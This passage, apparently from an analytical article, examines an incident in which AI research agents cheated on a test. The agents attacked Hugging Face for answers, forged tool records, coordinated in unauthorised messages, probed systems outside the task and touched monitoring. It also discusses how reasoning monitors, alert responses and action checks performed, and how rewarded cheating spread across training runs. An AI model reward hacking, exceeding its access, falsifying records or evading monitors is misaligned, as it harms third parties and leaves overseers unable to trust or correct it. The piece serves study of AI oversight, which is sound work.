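The attack had ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents had been writing openly about cheating for over two days by then. But OpenAI is judging a monitor it expanded after the event, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The response to the June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning, trace it to the right test and still let the test continue.

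OpenAI has therefore changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. A pause within an hour would have been quick enough in July, because the agents took days to build up to the attack, although hundreds of them joined within hours once one had found a way in.

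The internal coding monitor is too slow to stop a single harmful command. According to Entre Líneas, it reviews a session within 30 minutes after the session ends, when the agent has already acted. In its first five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and sent about a thousand moderate alerts to human reviewers, so the reviewing is manageable. OpenAI turned to a different tool, Auto-Review, for October's problem. Auto-Review checks an agent's actions before they take effect and now has instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring.

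It is therefore reasonable to expect that reading the reasoning can stop misbehaviour that develops slowly, provided that the monitor covers the work and staff are willing to halt it. This has not been demonstrated, since reading the reasoning stopped neither the July attack nor the October changes. Stopping fast misbehaviour requires a check on the action itself.

### Investigating afterwards

Written reasoning was much more useful after the attack. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, and could reconstruct from them who had organised the work, why agents joined and what the agents believed about the scorer. From a log of actions alone, an investigator would have seen agents taking data from Hugging Face and could easily have concluded that they only wanted the answers.

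The reasoning also helped because the agents had tampered with some records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false tool records in more than 7% of the transcripts, though these records were all small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false records unless the two reports refer to different logs.

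The amount of text was a serious obstacle. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, mentions a chain of thought of roughly 100 million tokens from a single attempt at another hacking test. At 250 words a minute, with three words to every four tokens, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read it. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they used AI agents for most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

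The team relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and the AI's reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. The team did not learn about the tampering or the main organiser until its third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, mainly concluded that researchers lack good ways to oversee large groups of agents. He considered it lucky that the agents under investigation reasoned in natural language, and he expects that future models may do most or all of this reasoning in their internal activations.

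Investigation is still the best-supported use of reading the reasoning. It doesn't require speed, and investigators can compare the reasoning with messages, actions and other agents' accounts, so they don't have to trust any one agent's explanation. It is less effective at establishing motives: the October transcripts show that the agents thought about the monitors, but OpenAI still can't tell whether the agents wanted to be rid of the monitors.

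### Correcting training

After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning from earlier training runs for the same behaviour. Cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the research model, and probing of systems outside the task had also become more common in one of those runs. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

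This is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of finished models, because it follows behaviour within training runs. It supports the claims that rewarding outcomes reinforces illegitimate methods when the tasks allow them, and that these habits can carry over to new situations. But OpenAI chose what to look for after the attack. The counts also come from reviews that relied on the agents' written reasoning, so part of the rise could reflect agents writing more openly about things they already did.

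Nobody outside the company has checked this account. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. The August investigation excluded both questions.

OpenAI can respond to such findings by repairing the broken tasks, so that cheating no longer earns a reward. It also plans to make wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. If those reward models grade the reasoning, they could teach later models to cheat without mentioning it, as Baker and colleagues found. Redwood Research adds that reasoning trained this way could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could learn to do the same if developers train them on that reasoning.

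Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to find faults in training, but rewarding or penalising that reasoning is risky. To tell whether a repair has worked, a developer also needs an independent measure of cheating, such as hidden tests or a check on which files the agent opened.
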